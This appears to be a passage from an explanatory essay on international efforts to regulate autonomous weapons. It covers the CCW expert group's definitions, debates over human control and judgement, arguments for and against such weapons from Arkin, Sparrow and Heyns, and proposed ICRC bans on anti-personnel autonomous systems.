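The commander in the example has met the first requirement and could easily meet the next two. The fourth is harder, because nobody can call the drones back if the enemy jams the radio. A timer that shuts the drones down after six hours would help somewhat, but it would not protect families who arrive at noon, while the drones are still active.

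American policy uses the word "judgment" rather than "control". The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials think the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and does not require manual control of the weapon. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A commander may therefore meet the standard before launching a weapon, whereas control in Wiener's sense has to continue after launch.

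In den Bosch had put roughly this question to the group in 2025, asking whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* from Reaching Critical Will, a women's disarmament programme. The ICRC is wary of relying on decisions made beforehand. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

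Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose its "specific forms and methods". Under that approach, a state could comply by describing whatever it already does. Türkiye joined the consensus in September only after stating for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. It added that these references should not require constant direct control.

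China has welcomed the expert group's report and was not one of the five countries that voted against negotiations. But in a 2022 working paper it proposed banning a very narrow class of weapons. To be banned, a weapon would have to be lethal, work without any human intervention, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and keep learning beyond what people expected. No competent general would want a weapon that nobody could stop, so the ban would rule out almost nothing that armies want.

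The group made more progress on which weapons the rules would cover. According to a UN transcript, in den Bosch said before the members adopted the definition that he understood it to include any system capable of selecting and attacking targets by itself, whatever its designers meant it for. On that reading, Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, would fall under the rules even if the company says that an operator makes the final decision.

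In den Bosch also addressed targets that people choose as a group. If the attackers have identified a particular formation, they have chosen the target. If they give the software only a category, such as tanks, and it determines which objects to attack, the weapon is autonomous. This distinction only partly resolves the case of the drone swarm that arrives after the tanks it was sent to attack have scattered. The brigade did identify a formation, but once the tanks are hiding among others of the same model, software that cannot tell them apart is in practice attacking a category.

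While diplomats work on these definitions, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. It aims to have the command operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November that DefenseScoop reported in December 2026. The Geneva group would then still have more than a year to finish its text.

### Might machines obey the law better?

A ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths if the weapons would have been more careful than soldiers. Ronald Arkin's case for such weapons starts with the soldier's fear. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits too long to shoot at an approaching car may die. A machine can wait until someone fires at it, because its owner loses only money if it is destroyed. It also would not kill to avenge dead friends, and its recordings could make a crime harder to hide.

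Arkin compares machines with real soldiers, who often behave badly or make mistakes. In an American army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. On the *Vincennes*, the computer had the airliner's altitude right, but the frightened crew got it wrong. Russia made a version of this argument in September 2026, when it told the other CCW members that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm from attacks. The argument is more credible than Russia, whose human drone pilots had been hunting civilians in Kherson.

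It is most convincing for targets that are easy to recognise, such as tanks, which almost always belong to an army. A person may be a fighter, a farmer with a tool, or a fighter who is trying to surrender. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Its concern covers wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

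Better recognition might one day remove that objection, but a lower error rate would still not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shoot at one car in 1,000 and machines at one in 2,000. An army with enough soldiers for ten checkpoints might afford forty automatic ones. If 1,000 cars pass each checkpoint, the soldiers will make ten mistakes and the machines will make twenty. Israel's use of Lavender suggests this danger is real, because faster targeting led the army to attack many more people. A machine's inability to panic would also not protect civilians if its owners wanted them attacked, as in Kherson.

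### Responsibility and dignity

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it is wrong to wage war with a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a column of soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer may have warned that the weapon sometimes does such things, and the commander did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

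A defender of the weapons can reply that the commander chose to use something unpredictable and should answer for that choice. The law often works this way for other dangerous things. The CCW draft similarly stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed this in March 2026 but argued that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people also have meaningful control. Otherwise a commander may be legally blamed for something they had no fair chance of preventing, and a court may well decline to convict.

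In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint that month, in den Bosch described the disagreement among governments. Some think existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, while Russia and the United States think it is enough. A state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime, but nobody on the American side was punished for shooting down Flight 655, although a captain turned the firing key. Commanders already escape responsibility quite often, and autonomous weapons would make it easier.

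Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made an argument from dignity in a 2013 report. He wrote that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, and that letting one make that decision treats the victim as a thing. On this view, it would be wrong for a machine to kill a lawful target even if it never made an error and someone could be punished for what it did.

One objection is that people in war rarely receive this kind of consideration anyway. An artillery crew does not think about the individuals under a shell, and the Russian channel that posted a video of an injured cyclist and added a smiley face did not respect her dignity. Still, a human attacker can change his mind. The Russian soldier near Bakhmut who pleaded with a drone survived because somebody watching decided to spare him. The argument is strongest for weapons that identify and attack people,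 and it gives little reason to object to software that shoots down missiles.

If better software removed most of the errors autonomous weapons make, the argument for a ban based on those errors would mostly disappear, but Heyns's objection would be just as strong. A government that opposes these weapons only because they are unreliable should therefore expect to change its mind.

### Rules for a commander who wants the harm

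Most of the proposals in Geneva deal with weapons that do something their users did not intend, and some would also restrain users who intend harm.

| Proposed rule | Effect on control by machines | Effect on control through machines |
|---|---|---|
| People must exercise judgement and control | Strong if they have time, information and a way to stop the attack | Weak, because the commander is one of those people |
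| Limits on area, duration and number of attacks | Strong, because errors stay within the limits | Moderate, because the commander usually sets the limits |
| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | Strong | Moderate, because it excludes homes and civilian vehicles |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Strong | Strong for these weapons, but none for piloted drones |
| No use of autonomous weapons to attack civilians | Weak against mistakes | Depends on enforcement, because such attacks are already illegal |
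| People remain responsible for every use | Moderate, because it gives them a reason to check | Strong only if someone can prosecute them |

The third and fourth rules come from the ICRC. Military objectives "by nature" include tanks, warships and military radars. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be taking children to school by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. The CCW GGE on LAWS had included the "by nature" restriction in its December 2025 draft, but it was missing from the version that members received the next summer. The ICRC asked them to put it back.

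The ICRC proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and it would also cover a drone that searches for human shapes. Human Rights Watch wants a similar ban but was willing to leave it for later negotiations. On 3 December, twelve days after the conference, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on governments to return to the idea.

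Such a ban would matter most to people protesting against their own government. The CCW regulates armed conflict, so its rules might not apply when police break up a demonstration. The ICRC expects that police forces would acquire armies' anti-personnel weapons, and that using them would probably violate human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort. Its proposed ban covers development as well as use, so police would have difficulty buying these weapons because no company could lawfully develop them. Human Rights Watch also wants the text to refer to human rights law, which applies in peacetime.

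The word "lethal" could leave another gap. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that China, Russia, the United States, Ukraine and several others insisted on keeping it, while many other states argued that the law does not distinguish between weapons by whether they kill. A government could claim that a machine that fires rubber bullets at protesters is not lethal and so not covered by the rules.

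The rules would also leave out most of the software that has helped to kill people in recent wars. Lavender and Maven supplied targets for people to approve, so neither is an autonomous weapon under the group's definition. A commander could avoid the rules by using software in the same way. If the ICRC's ban became law, the colonel with the armed towers could bring back the corporal, who has four seconds and a grainy picture, and say that a person now selects every target. To prevent this, the law would have to specify what the corporal must be able to see, how much time the corporal must have, and what happens if the corporal refuses. A duty of human control does little to stop the colonel by itself, but without one, a ban on machines that target people would be easy to evade.
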